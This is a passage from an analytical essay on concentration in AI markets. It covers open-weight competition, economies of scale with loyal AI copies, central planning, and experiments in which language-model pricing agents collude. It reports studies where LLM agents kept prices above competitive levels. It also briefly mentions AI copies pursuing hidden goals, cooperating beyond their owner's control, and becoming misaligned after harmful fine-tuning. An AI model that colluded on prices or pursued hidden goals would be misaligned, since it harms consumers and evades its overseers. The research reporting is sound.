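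Other estimates of the gap are somewhat higher. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the lag on its own index has averaged four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, which compared 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train for public tests, deliberately or by accident, so the longer figure may be closer to what customers experience. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models.

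Even so, a lag of less than a year is short by the standards of most industries, and Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models of the same measured ability. Yet the open-weight share of OpenRouter tokens rose only from about 25% to 45% between January and August 2025, and by December it was back at 25%. The researchers suggest that benchmarks may not measure differences that matter to users, or that users may worry about privacy, support and unfamiliar brands.

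Open-weight models have a smaller share among American businesses. In *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍！*, the journalist 岳 (2026) summarised further findings from Menlo's report, which draws on a September survey of almost 400 business decision-makers. Open-weight models rose from 11% to 19% of the tokens that American businesses used, while their share of spending fell from 6% to 4%. A million tokens cost about $0.13 on average from an open-weight model and $0.70 from a closed one, so 19% of the tokens comes to about 4% of the money.

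Spending on open-weight models is about as concentrated as spending on APIs in general. Kimi models took 61% of it, DeepSeek's 15%, GLM models 11%, Meta's Llama 7% and Alibaba's Qwen 3%, which gives an HHI of about 4,100. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, calls their adoption "brutally concentrated" and explains that a crowded field leaves most entrants with hardly any users. Concentration matters less for open-weight models, because a customer who has downloaded Kimi can keep using it even if its developer, Moonshot, closes or changes its terms.

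The discount may also be shrinking for the most capable models. When Kimi K3.1 Pro was released in October 2026, Moonshot charged $10 per million output tokens to use it through its service, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 and the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Other companies could offer the model for less once Moonshot had published the weights.

### What would a hundredfold disadvantage do?

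Barnett claims that a developer a hundredfold behind the leader in computing would get practically none of the market. One rough way to test this is to convert that gap into a gap in time.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts models and tests from different years on one scale. It estimates that better methods reduce the computing needed for a given ability about sixfold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold reduction takes about 2.6 years (6^2.6 ≈ 100). If the leading developers also triple their computing every year, their effective computing grows eighteenfold a year, and a hundredfold gain takes about 1.6 years. A developer with a hundredth of the leaders' computing, but equally good methods, would therefore match the best models of 1.6 to 2.6 years earlier.

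In December 2025 that meant a model about as good as GPT-4 or slightly better. GPT-4 scores 0.24 on the ability index that Demirer and colleagues used. The models used on OpenRouter averaged 0.51 for programming, 0.37 for trivia and 0.32 for translation, so even in the least demanding category, people were on average using a clearly better model than GPT-4. Such a developer might still find some users, but it would be selling an ability whose price had fallen a thousandfold. Barnett's claim looks right when measured by revenue.

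More than two developers may be able to survive, because the serious competitors are far less than a hundredfold behind. On the same assumptions, Kimi's 93-day lag corresponds to a disadvantage of about 1.6 to 2.1 times. Its developer could have had much less computing than this implies and made up the difference by learning from the leaders' outputs. Customers also often don't want the best model. On OpenRouter in late 2025, nine-tenths of tokens came from models that scored about 0.6 or less, when the best available scored above 0.7.

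### How much money does it take to keep up?

A single training run may be a smaller obstacle than outsiders had assumed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Many used "considerably less", according to the passage quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A commenter replied that Anthropic's very largest models may still have used more.

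If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. Dozens of companies and governments could afford that, and it is about a tenth of Matsuoka's estimate for a frontier training run in 2026.

But a run of that size is only a small part of Anthropic's computing bill. Much of the bill pays for experiments that researchers use to work out what to do in the final run. If progress comes mainly from better methods, as Kaplan argues, a newcomer with $140 million still has to discover those methods, hire people who know them or copy the results. Methods spread more easily than chips, through publications and departing staff, which may be why so many developers have stayed within a year of the leaders.

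Menlo estimates that in 2026 companies across the industry were spending at a rate of $102.5 billion a year on developing models, while businesses were spending $176.8 billion a year on using AI. Menlo describes this as $1.70 of revenue for every dollar of development. The ratio overstates how well the model developers are doing, because 31% of the revenue goes to companies other than the three leaders and the revenue also has to cover the cost of running the models. But it leaves out what consumers pay. It was still unclear whether the present number of frontier developers could recover their costs.

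### Different layers, different concentration

AI products depend on chips, data centres, models and applications, each of which has its own market. For example, a hundred equal sellers of legal software would have an HHI of 100. If they bought their models in the proportions shown in the table above, the HHI for those models would still be over 4,000.

A handful of companies design the leading AI chips, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes most of them. Use of the chips is less concentrated. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. The rest gives other companies some means to train or run their own models, although Google and the other large cloud companies own a lot of it.

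Hosting has opened up fastest. The number of companies running models for OpenRouter's customers rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025, and each of the 14 most widely available open-weight models had at least ten of these hosts. A host needs the creator's permission to run a closed model. Customers could get Gemini only from Google, but they could get Claude from Anthropic, Google, Amazon or Microsoft. Having several hosts protects a customer if a data centre fails, but not if Claude itself has a fault, because each host runs the same model.

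Model developers lead in some applications but not others. Menlo estimates that businesses spent at an annual rate of $34 billion on AI coding tools in 2026, and that $24 billion of this went to the model developers' own products, up from $1 billion a year earlier. Sales of independent coding tools almost tripled over the same year, to $10 billion, but this was less than a third of the market. Established software companies were ahead in software for IT departments, data science and human resources. So far, the model developers have moved furthest into coding, the one application where agents already do a great deal of paid work.

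### A lasting oligopoly or a temporary lead?

The market for frontier models was an oligopoly in 2026, meaning that a few firms made most of the sales. People disagree about whether it will last. Those who expect it to can point to the lack of new closed developers for most of 2025, the leaders' growing share of spending, and customers who tend to replace one Claude model with the next. The leaders' position also seems to give them some bargaining power. Anthropic took a hard line on discounts for large customers in 2026, according to The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending*.

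The same article reports that this gave OpenAI an opening to offer more flexible terms, as one would expect in a contested market. SpaceXAI's share of Ramp's customers rose by 2.2 percentage points in one month, and Google's fall shows that wealth and an early position don't guarantee a large share. Deedy Das, a partner at Menlo, says in 岳's article that frontier models are extremely hard to build, which gives the top laboratories a huge advantage, but that no company's lead is permanent.

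The evidence best fits that middle view. A small group of providers has formed, and its members can still overtake one another. How long the group stays small probably depends on open-weight developers, who have kept within months of the frontier while receiving about 4% of what American businesses spend on models. If investors or governments keep funding them, customers will have an alternative that no provider can withdraw. If that funding stops, open-weight models could quickly fall further behind, and the prices and turnover of 2025 would be a poor guide to later years.

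Fast turnover is also less reassuring about safety than about prices. Fradkin found that a better model gains most of its initial users within a few weeks of release. In a contested market, customers can leave a bad model quickly, but a new model can also reach a large share of them before anyone has used it for long.

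## Could AI remove the limits on how large a firm can grow?

A provider whose model can do every job cheaply has no obvious reason to take over every business, because it can sell the model to hospitals, for example, without running any. Economists have asked for almost a century why companies do some work themselves and buy the rest from others. Their answers help explain what limits a firm's size and why no single firm runs the whole economy. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, argued in 2019 that advanced AI would remove the most important of these limits.

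### Why firms stop growing

In 1933, the economist Frank Knight observed that the prospect of monopoly profit gives firms "a powerful incentive to continuous and unlimited expansion". Hadfield and Koh quote him in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) when they ask why one big firm doesn't produce everything.

In 1937, Ronald Coase asked why people form firms at all if markets work well. He answered that using a market has costs. A bakery that needs its accounts done has to find a bookkeeper, agree a price, write a contract and check the work. If it employs a bookkeeper, it avoids most of the bargaining but has to manage one more person. In Coase's theory, as *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) summarises it, a firm grows until organising one more task internally costs as much as buying it from outside.

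Managers know this as the make-or-buy decision. Oliver Williamson later identified three features of a transaction that affect it: how specialised the necessary investments are, how hard the contract is to write and monitor, and how often the transaction recurs. For example, a supplier that builds a factory to make doors for one car has nobody else to sell them to, so the carmaker can demand a lower price once the factory is finished. The two companies can avoid this problem, which economists call hold-up, by merging. Paper clips are generic, so a company that uses them doesn't need to own the factory to avoid hold-up. According to *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026), research on business software broadly supports the prediction that companies build what is specific to them and buy what is generic.

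Managing people also becomes harder as a firm grows, partly because employees have their own aims. An owner wants a project finished, while the manager in charge may want a bigger budget, a promotion or an easier week. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. Firms spend money on supervisors, audits and bonuses to control it, but some employees still hide bad news.

Hanson had this research in mind when he compared fears about large AI services with Marx and Engels's prediction of a few giant firms in *How Lumpy AI Services?*. He wrote that most scholars no longer expect unregulated firms to become huge. A firm gains from doing work itself when it needs close coordination with the firm's main decisions or when contracts are hard to write. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. He added that governments already encourage large technology firms, for instance by taxing exchanges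 between companies but not within them. The failure of the old prediction is a good reason to be sceptical of new ones, but all the firms it was tested against depended on human employees.

### Dai's argument

Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, began with reasons bigger firms can be more efficient. One is fixed costs, such as the cost of training a model. Another is that monopolies in different industries can gain by merging. Suppose one monopolist makes a motor for $20 and a second builds it into a pump at no further cost. Customers would take 100 pumps if they were free, and one fewer for each dollar added to the price. If each firm sets its price to maximize its own profit, the motor sells for $60 and the pump for $80. Customers buy 20 pumps, and the two firms together earn $1,200. A merged firm would treat the motor as costing $20 and charge $60 for the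 pump. It would sell 40 pumps and earn $1,600, so customers would pay less and the owners would earn more.

The two firms could get the same result without merging if the motor maker charged $20 per motor plus a fixed annual fee. But they would have to agree on the fee, and each has a reason to hide how much the deal is worth to it.

Dai then argued that the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. Ten people form 45 pairs, and 100 people form 4,950. At some size, the extra coordination cost cancels the savings from being bigger, and the firm stops growing.

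Dai then imagined a company whose workers are all artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of human work. Each worker is intent-aligned to the chief executive, so it tries to do what the chief executive wants. One copy of the AI can ask another what a project will really cost and get an honest answer. The company needs no bonuses to keep workers honest and no auditors to catch cheating. Dai thought this would remove nearly all the coordination costs that come from differences in values, which would let firms grow much bigger. He saw no reason, on efficiency alone, why copies of one AI shouldn't control everything.

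It matters a great deal whether AI removes all the costs of coordination or only most of them. Suppose a firm with n workers has a fixed cost F, and each worker spends c × n on coordination because a bigger firm has more colleagues to deal with. Leaving out wages, the cost per worker is

F/n + cn,

which is lowest when n = √(F/c). If F is $1 million and c is $1, the best size is 1,000 workers. If AI cuts c by 99%, the best size is 10,000. That is a much larger firm, but it is still one firm among many. Only if c falls to zero does the limit disappear.

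Hadfield and Koh also think the traditional obstacles to growth seem "intrinsic to humans but not to AI", because people communicate slowly and most of them dislike work. They describe a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which firms can merge or split their capabilities. In the model, the economy switches suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large ones operating across many industries as AI makes it cheaper to keep unrelated capabilities in one organisation and as different markets come to value the same capabilities.

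Dai's argument is strongest if alignment succeeds. Shah, who had earlier defended unified systems against Drexler, called it quite compelling, assuming developers can build intent-aligned human-level AI. If the copies are not loyal, the chief executive has an agency problem with the entire workforce and needs auditors again. Hadfield and Koh compare this difficulty to writing a contract, because designers cannot specify everything they want from an AI and so cannot be sure what it is pursuing. The copies might still cooperate well with one another, which would produce a large organisation that its owner didn't control.

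The argument also depends on the copies working for the same organization. Two rival law firms can rent the same model, but if each copy serves its own client, the copies have as much reason to conceal things from each other as human lawyers do. A provider therefore doesn't create one giant firm just by renting its model to many customers. To do that, it would have to use the copies itself or have them all work for a single customer.

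### Earlier arguments about loyal copies

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, made a similar argument about emulations, software models that reproduce the behaviour of particular human brains. A company could save a copy of a worker at her most alert, run it for an hour, delete it and start again from the saved copy. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on short tasks. Frequent replacement would also keep the copies' values from diverging. Most workers would object to being deleted, so the method favours groups whose members would sacrifice themselves for shared aims. He called such groups superorganisms and expected them to dominate an unregulated market, since even a modest advantage would let them outbid rivals for computing power.

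Nick Bostrom applied the idea to AI in *Superintelligence* (2014). In a passage that a reader quoted under Dai's post, he argued that the parts of an AI system need not have preferences of their own, so the system could avoid many of the inefficiencies of human organisations. It would have no disgruntled employees for competitors to poach or bribe. Bostrom noted that "perfectly loyal parts" would also make it easier for the system to pursue hidden goals over a long period.

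Dai thought AGI could do more than emulations to remove limits on firm size. An employer using emulations has to choose between copying the best human mind for each job, which brings in different values, and copying one mind for every job, which gives up some skill. He thought copies of an AI could specialise and probably keep their shared values.

That last assumption is open to doubt. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a language model to write code with security flaws, and the model then suggested hiring an assassin to someone having trouble with their spouse. Training for one task had changed the model's behaviour in an unrelated one. The task was harmful, so ordinary specialisation may not have such effects, but an employer would have to check.

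Hanson had raised a more general version of this doubt in his reply to Shulman, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He wrote that in successful systems, both in nature and in human organisations, values are shared closely on a small scale, as in a team, and much less on a large one. When parts of a large system adapt to different conditions, their values may diverge, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of effort. He also thought property rights, contracts and trade could achieve most of the gains Shulman described. He argued that Shulman had shown at most that such organisations would be somewhat larger than today's, and that even workers with identical values might coordinate badly.

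Dai said this last point left him somewhat unsure of his own argument, because he couldn't find where Hanson had explained what else coordination depends on, and Hanson hadn't answered when asked.

### Shah's objections

Shah suggested one such factor in the discussion under Dai's post. In the large companies where he had worked, the difficulty was that the company's plan, so far as it had one, was too large and complicated for him to understand, not that his aims differed from the company's. Perfectly loyal workers would face the same problem, since explaining the whole plan to everybody takes time.

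Dai replied that loyal workers wouldn't need to know the whole plan. A giant firm could let each division run like a separate company, with a chief executive who looked for the rare cases where coordination would help. The divisions could charge one another what things actually cost, as the merged pump company does. Shah became more convinced that agency problems are significantly larger than the other costs of size. But neither had measurements, and the result of the formula above depends on how much of the cost is left.

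Shah's second objection was that a giant firm loses the information that competition provides. When separate companies do the same job, customers can see which does it best, and the worst ones fail. Divisions of one firm survive or fail together. Dai answered that the firm could keep separate accounts for each division and close the ones that lost money. Shah accepted this, but he had been picturing divisions that were each the only supplier in their field, which would leave the firm with no replacement for a bad one. He wasn't sure that would happen and guessed that the effect was small.

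This limit on a firm's growth may not be small. Accounts show whether a division covers its costs at the prices the firm has set, but not whether another company would have found a better way to do the work. A firm could create rival divisions to find out, but it would then pay for much of the duplication that a merger is supposed to eliminate.

Shah's third objection was that institutions already prevent companies from gaining too much power, and he saw no strong reason to expect that to change. Dai thought merger law might not cover a merger between monopolies in different industries. As he understood it, the law forbids mergers that reduce competition, and such monopolies don't compete with each other. Shah guessed that the spirit of the law would apply anyway. Both said they knew little about the subject.

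### Could a state put its economy under one AI?

*AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* ends by extending its argument from firms to countries. Dai found it plausible that some countries would nationalise all their productive resources and place them under one AI, perhaps intent-aligned to a supreme leader or a small group. If this were much more efficient, those countries would outcompete the ones that refused. Shulman had expected similar pressure on a country that banned superorganisms, which might fall so far behind economically and militarily that it had to give up the ban.

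Shah was more worried about governments than about companies, since a government writes the laws that limit everyone else. But he questioned whether competition would force countries to centralise. Markets become efficient because inefficient companies go bankrupt, but inefficient countries usually survive. He agreed that direct military competition would create the pressure Dai described. Dai added that leaders and voters also want power and prestige for their country, and that authoritarian governments would tend to centralise anyway.

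Dai pointed out that many people in the West supported central planning when the Soviet economy looked as if it might outperform theirs. He acknowledged that the episode is also a warning about predicting the future from theory, as he was doing. Loyal workers would solve only part of the planners' problem, because planners also need to know what to produce.

### Can headquarters know enough?

Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no planner could know enough to run an economy well, because much of the necessary knowledge is local, short-lived or hard to put into words. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask what happens to this argument when AI can record such knowledge and send it to the centre.

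One of their examples is a chain of cafés with a headquarters and two local managers. If only the manager knows what the neighbourhood likes, it is better for her to own the café, because ownership rewards her for learning more. Headquarters gains nothing from owning a café that it can't run without her. Once AI can transfer what she knows, central ownership is better whenever

λ > 1 + 3α.

Here, λ is the factor by which an extra investment's value is multiplied when headquarters directs both cafés together, and α, which lies between 0 and 1, is the share of her own investment's value that a manager could get without headquarters. If α is 0.2, central ownership is certain to be better once λ exceeds 1.6.

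Headquarters also has to be able to process the information it receives. If there are N cafés and it can follow only K of them, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With ten cafés and α still at 0.2, λ has to exceed about 6.2 if headquarters can follow two cafés, but only about 1.24 if it can follow all ten. AI that reads every sales record would therefore make central control worthwhile in many more cases. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership can also be better at lower values of λ.

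Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that some decisions would stay local even if machines made all of them. For example, a radio signal takes minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so a Mars rover has to make some decisions by itself. They expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy.

The economist Avi Goldfarb replied in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that knowledge can also move away from the centre. In a franchise, headquarters often has the skills that are hard to write down, such as marketing and managing suppliers, while the local owner follows a manual. AI could give the local owner those skills and make headquarters unnecessary, according to Goldfarb. He cites an experiment in which individuals with AI did as well as teams without it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge this possibility, but think the centre keeps its advantage where local decisions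 depend heavily on one another. Their argument seems right for a delivery network, where one late truck affects many shops, but less convincing for a chain of cafés.

### AI also makes it cheaper to buy from others

Coase's theory compares the cost of using a market with the cost of organizing work inside a firm, and Dai's argument is mostly about the second. Using a market means finding out prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps to them. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents may be able to do all of this very cheaply. They expect significant shifts in what firms make themselves and what they buy, but they don't predict that firms will shrink.

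Whether AI leads firms to do more work themselves depends on whether it reduces the cost of managing that work faster than the cost of arranging for suppliers to do it. Suppose a company would spend $100 managing a job itself or $120 arranging for a supplier to do it. If AI halves both costs, the company still does the job itself. If AI halves the first cost and cuts the second by three-quarters, managing the job costs $50 and arranging for a supplier costs $30, so the company uses the supplier.

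Some people who study business software expect AI to favor buying from other firms over doing the work in-house. According to *Going Headless?* (2026), customers used to choose complete AI products for work such as accounting because connecting separate parts cost more, but agents can now connect many of the parts cheaply. Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, explain the saving by counting connections. Linking each of 50 suppliers to every other takes 1,225 links, while connecting them all to one shared standard takes 50. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use almost the same arithmetic to argue for a strong headquarters. Both a headquarters and a shared standard reduce the number of links, so the count alone can't show which is better.

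Klein and Wieczorek founded a company that builds such systems, but they expect smaller firms only where knowledge changes quickly, customers can switch systems easily and suppliers can agree on standards. They also accept that AI lowers the cost of managing a large firm. Earlier attempts to build business software from independent services often disappointed, for example because two services used the same name for different data. Language models may handle such mismatches better.

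Two problems with buying from outside the firm seem harder for AI to remove. A company that buys legal advice produced by a chain of outside agents may still have to defend that advice, and *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) says ordinary cost comparisons leave out this responsibility. Buyers and sellers also have conflicting interests. Shahidi and colleagues expect buyers' agents to withhold information to get a better price, as human buyers do, and AI can make bargaining almost free without removing that conflict. This conflict is the best remaining argument for Dai's giant firm, though it matters less for standard goods, where a buyer can compare many sellers.

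AI providers could still be large even if their customers became smaller. Klein and Wieczorek note that economies of scale in training could produce new giants among foundation model suppliers, even while the firms that build applications split up.

### What the figures on firm size show

Most of the evidence that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig review concerns older information technology. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell its shops when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Walmart connected its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store stocked. American retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 but only about a quarter by 2017. The share of the four largest retailers rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%.

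Across the American private sector, the share of the four largest firms in an industry has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. This is a modest move in the direction Marx and Engels predicted, and it has other possible causes, such as private-equity firms buying up small businesses.

Firms that invest heavily in information technology grow larger, but mainly in sales rather than staff. AI could widen that difference. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has predicted billion-dollar companies with one employee. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention his prediction as a sign of centralisation, while Goldfarb thinks it could equally be a sign of radical decentralisation. Such a company would probably rent its AI from another firm.

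Evidence about AI itself is much thinner. In September 2025, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig still listed two basic tests as future work: whether firms that adopt AI centralise their decisions, and whether industries that use more AI become more concentrated. Ramp's 2026 spending data don't settle either question. They show that a small group of mostly venture-backed companies buys most of the AI, but not whether AI has made those companies larger than they would otherwise have been.

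## How does this differ from market power and collusion?

In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson noted that people fear big firms for several reasons: efficiency of scale, market power, collusion and the corruption of government. Efficiency explains how a firm becomes large, but a firm may overcharge, fix prices with rivals or buy political favours whether or not efficiency made it large. None of these concerns is about the product's values. A steel monopolist can overcharge for steel, but the steel doesn't influence what customers build with it. An AI model influences the work it is used for, so it can cause harm even if its provider charges a fair price.

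### Market power and the Lerner index

In 1934, the economist Abba Lerner proposed a simple measure of market power:

L = (P − MC)/P

The Lerner index measures market power as (P − MC)/P, where P is the price and MC is the marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. The index is zero when the price equals marginal cost and approaches one as the price rises far above it. If a firm sets its price to maximise profit, its index is higher when its customers can leave less easily. A firm that would lose 4% of its sales by raising its price 1% has an index of 1/4, and one that would lose only 2% has an index of 1/2.

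AI providers can score high on this index without making any profit. In the earlier example of a model that costs $2 per million tokens to run, the average cost was $3 with heavy use and $12 with a tenth of that use. A provider that charges exactly its average cost has an index of 0.33 in the first case and 0.83 in the second. The smaller provider appears to have much more market power, though both only cover their costs. If it charged its marginal cost of $2, it would recover none of its development costs. Determining whether a provider overcharges requires comparing its price with its average cost, which includes development.

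High AI prices can also hurt people who never buy AI. Athey and Scott Morton (2025) model an economy that imports AI from abroad and describe a "double harm" to workers. Cheap AI displaces some workers and lowers their wages, and they can lose again if a provider with market power later raises its price. The fall in wages could happen even without market power.

### A sole provider that overcharges nobody

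William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig argued in 1982 that even a sole supplier may be unable to overcharge. In what they called a contestable market, a newcomer can use the same technology as the existing firm and leave without losing its investment. If the existing firm charged more than its average cost, a newcomer could undercut it and leave once the price fell. The threat of entry is enough to keep the price at average cost. The usual example is an airline route, because an airline that fails on one route can fly its planes on another.

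Contestability depends on sunk costs, which a firm can't recover when it leaves. A company that hosts an open-weight model can rent chips for a month and then stop, so hosting is close to contestable. Frontier training is much less contestable. A new developer can resell its chips but can't recover what it spent on experiments and training, and it has to expect the existing provider to cut prices as soon as the new model appears.

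Suppose the threat of entry forces a sole provider to charge exactly its average cost. Its model still drafts contracts, screens job applicants, chooses suppliers and answers medical questions, millions of times a day. If the model slightly favours one kind of supplier, it shifts purchases across the whole economy, even though no customer is overcharged for AI.

The threat of entry could still give a sole provider a reason to fix faults that customers notice and dislike, since a newcomer could offer a model without those faults at the same price. But customers won't leave over a bias they can't detect, and they may not leave over harm to somebody else, such as a job applicant whom the model wrongly rejects.

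### Four combinations of breadth and market power

A service can be broad or narrow, and its provider can have strong or weak market power.

| Service | Market power | Example | Possible harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Weak | One of many models that sort parking permits | Errors in one task, until customers switch |
| Narrow | Strong | The only approved model for reading a certain medical scan | High prices and poor service, and errors in one task that customers can't escape |
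| Broad | Weak | The average-cost provider described above | The same bad disposition in thousands of tasks, for as long as customers don't notice or don't mind |
| Broad | Strong | A general provider with no serious rival | High prices, and bad dispositions in thousands of tasks even after customers notice them |

The scan reader poses a familiar problem for competition authorities. That problem may be serious for patients, but it can't spread to contract law. The average-cost provider is the clearest example of the worry Hanson described. In 2026, leading providers were still competing hard and may not have been covering their costs, so their pricing was closer to that of the average-cost provider than to that of the provider with no rival.

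One company can fall into different rows in different fields. On OpenRouter, for example, translation was far more concentrated than AI use as a whole, so a general provider might have a lot of market power over translators but little over programmers.

Breadth may also create market power over time. Stucke and Ezrachi, in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, argue that a firm controlling several connected markets has more power than one that dominates a single platform. Their examples are Google, Apple, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, whose businesses supply one another with data and users. An AI provider could gain the same kind of position. But a provider whose model does many jobs has little power over customers who can easily move all of those jobs to another model.

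### Agreements, and algorithms that learn

The most familiar form of collusion is an agreement between rival firms to keep prices high. American law forbids such agreements regardless of their effect, and firms can make them without AI. Safety agreements between laboratories have a different purpose, and AI systems that secretly cooperate against people are a separate danger.

Pricing software can produce a similar result without an agreement. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, studied Q-learning, a simple form of machine learning. A Q-learning program keeps a table of estimates of the long-run profit from each price in each situation. It tries a price, then adjusts the estimate based on what it earns. The researchers had these programs compete in simulated markets, with 1,000 sessions for each set of conditions. The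 programs couldn't communicate and had no instructions to collude.

Prices usually settled a little below the monopoly level and well above the competitive one. When one program cut its price, the others responded with low prices for a while and then gradually returned to high ones. This pattern matters because economists define collusion by a system of rewards and punishments that makes undercutting unprofitable, not just by high prices. But the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this behavior, which raised doubts about whether it would happen in real markets.

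Language models learn much faster. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave each firm its own AI agent and told the agent to maximise long-run profit. They didn't suggest collusion or mention that the competitor was a computer. Pairs of agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Cao and Hu (2026) report in *LLM Collusion* that GPT-4 agents did so within 100 rounds.

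Small changes in the instructions made a large difference. When the instructions stressed long-run profit again, the firms earned close to what a monopolist would. When they mentioned that a lower price could increase sales, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. To find out why, the researchers reset some markets to an earlier point and replaced an agent's reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars. Prices then rose substantially, which is good evidence that fear of a price war helped keep prices high. An August 2026 revision reports that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2.

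### Rivals that take advice from the same model

Two firms that use the same model may also coordinate because they receive the same advice. Cao and Hu show how this could happen with two sellers that each choose a high or a low price. In one version of their example, each seller earns 3 if both prices are high and 2 if both are low. If the prices differ, the seller with the low price earns 3.5 and the other earns 1.5. Each seller would therefore earn more by choosing the low price, whatever the other does.

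Now suppose that both sellers follow advice from the same model. The model leans towards high or low prices with equal probability, and each seller has a 90% chance of getting advice that matches that leaning. A seller advised to charge the high price earns 2.73 on average, because its rival has probably received the same advice. A seller advised to charge the low price earns 2.27. If the provider retrains the model on these results, the model will recommend high prices more often. A seller that ignored the high-price advice and charged less would have earned 3.23, but the training data contain few such cases.

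The result depends on how reliably the advice matches the model's leaning. If each seller earns 2r when both prices are high, where r is between 1 and 2, the critical reliability is

ρ = ½ × (1 + √((2 − r)/r)).

In the example r is 1.5, so the critical value is about 79%. Below it, the model ends up recommending low prices, while above it the outcome depends on the starting point. At 90%, the model moves to mostly high prices unless it initially favours them less than about 8% of the time. A revised version, *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture*, adds that using different providers pushes the market towards competition.

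This mechanism is possible, but nobody has yet shown it operating in a real market. The provider would have to learn how the sellers' prices turned out and retrain the model on that information. Cao and Hu point out that some providers collect users' data by default, but the Google and Anthropic policies they cite cover consumer chats, which are very different from a database of shop prices and profits.

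*Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Creel and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler mechanism that needs no retraining. Two firms use algorithms to predict which customers will buy only at a discount. Suppose each algorithm is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, a customer who needs the discount has a 4% chance of being refused by both firms (0.2 × 0.2). If both firms use the same algorithm, the chance is 20%. In the model, customers always lose when the errors become more alike. Firms sometimes gain enough to prefer a less accurate algorithm because it matches their rival's.

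### Does it help if the models differ?

If identical models encourage high prices, then using different ones ought to lower them. The experiments give only partial support to this idea.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, simulated markets with agents built on DeepSeek-R1. When two agents both aimed at long-run profit, their markup over the competitive price was 22%. The markup fell to 10% when one agent aimed at immediate profit instead, and to 7% when one had less data about its rival's prices. But it was still 21% when a large model was paired with a smaller one, because the large model set a high price and the small one followed. The number of sellers mattered more. The markup was 36% with three agents, 11% with four and 3% with five.

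In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) compared models from four providers. Each market had four sellers, and Lee tested 11 combinations of models, running each one 20 times for 200 rounds. In the results below, 0% means sellers earned the competitive profit and 100% means they earned as much as a monopolist would.

| Models used by the four sellers | Average result |
|---|---|
| All Claude | 79% |
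| All Gemini | 72% |
| All DeepSeek | 24% |
| All GPT | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% |
| One of each | 2% |

The GPT result came from prices that were too high. GPT sellers charged 2.62 on average, above the 2.05 a monopolist would have charged, and lost so many customers that their profits fell. Mixed markets averaged 31% and single-model markets 40%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The market with one model of each kind looks much more competitive, but this result is no longer statistically clear after correcting for the number of mixtures Lee tested. Two providers are therefore not reliably better than one, and the outcome depends heavily on which two they are.

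Lee used each provider's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible, so stronger models may behave differently. How firms set up their agents also matters. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports that prices approached monopoly levels in some markets made up only of language models and reached competitive levels in others. Agents given summaries of past prices, along with their rivals' prices, seemed less able to keep prices high.

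Most evidence from real markets concerns older software. Cao and Hu cite a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose by 28% where two local competitors had both adopted pricing algorithms. Lee notes that margins did not rise where only one had.

American law has trouble with these cases because it generally looks for an agreement. In *Gibson*, a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software. The hotels usually followed its recommendations, and some could have it set their prices automatically. The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp thinks the court was wrong (*algorithmic price fixing*). He adds that California has since banned distributing a shared pricing algorithm if the distributor coerces others into using the algorithm's prices. Jo and colleagues suggest that when a firm chooses a worse algorithm that matches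 its rival's, courts could treat that choice as a sign of coordination.

A provider whose model keeps petrol prices high may have no market power of its own and may gain nothing from the extra profit. The model is disposed to avoid starting price wars, and this disposition would affect every market where sellers used it. A competition authority would see the effect as collusion, but the cause is much closer to Hanson's "wrong values".

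### Would competition get rid of bad values?

One objection is that this risk is just market power. A provider with a badly behaved model should lose its customers unless something stops them from leaving, and whatever stops them is a form of market power. The objection is nearly true by definition if market power includes the ability to keep quality low.

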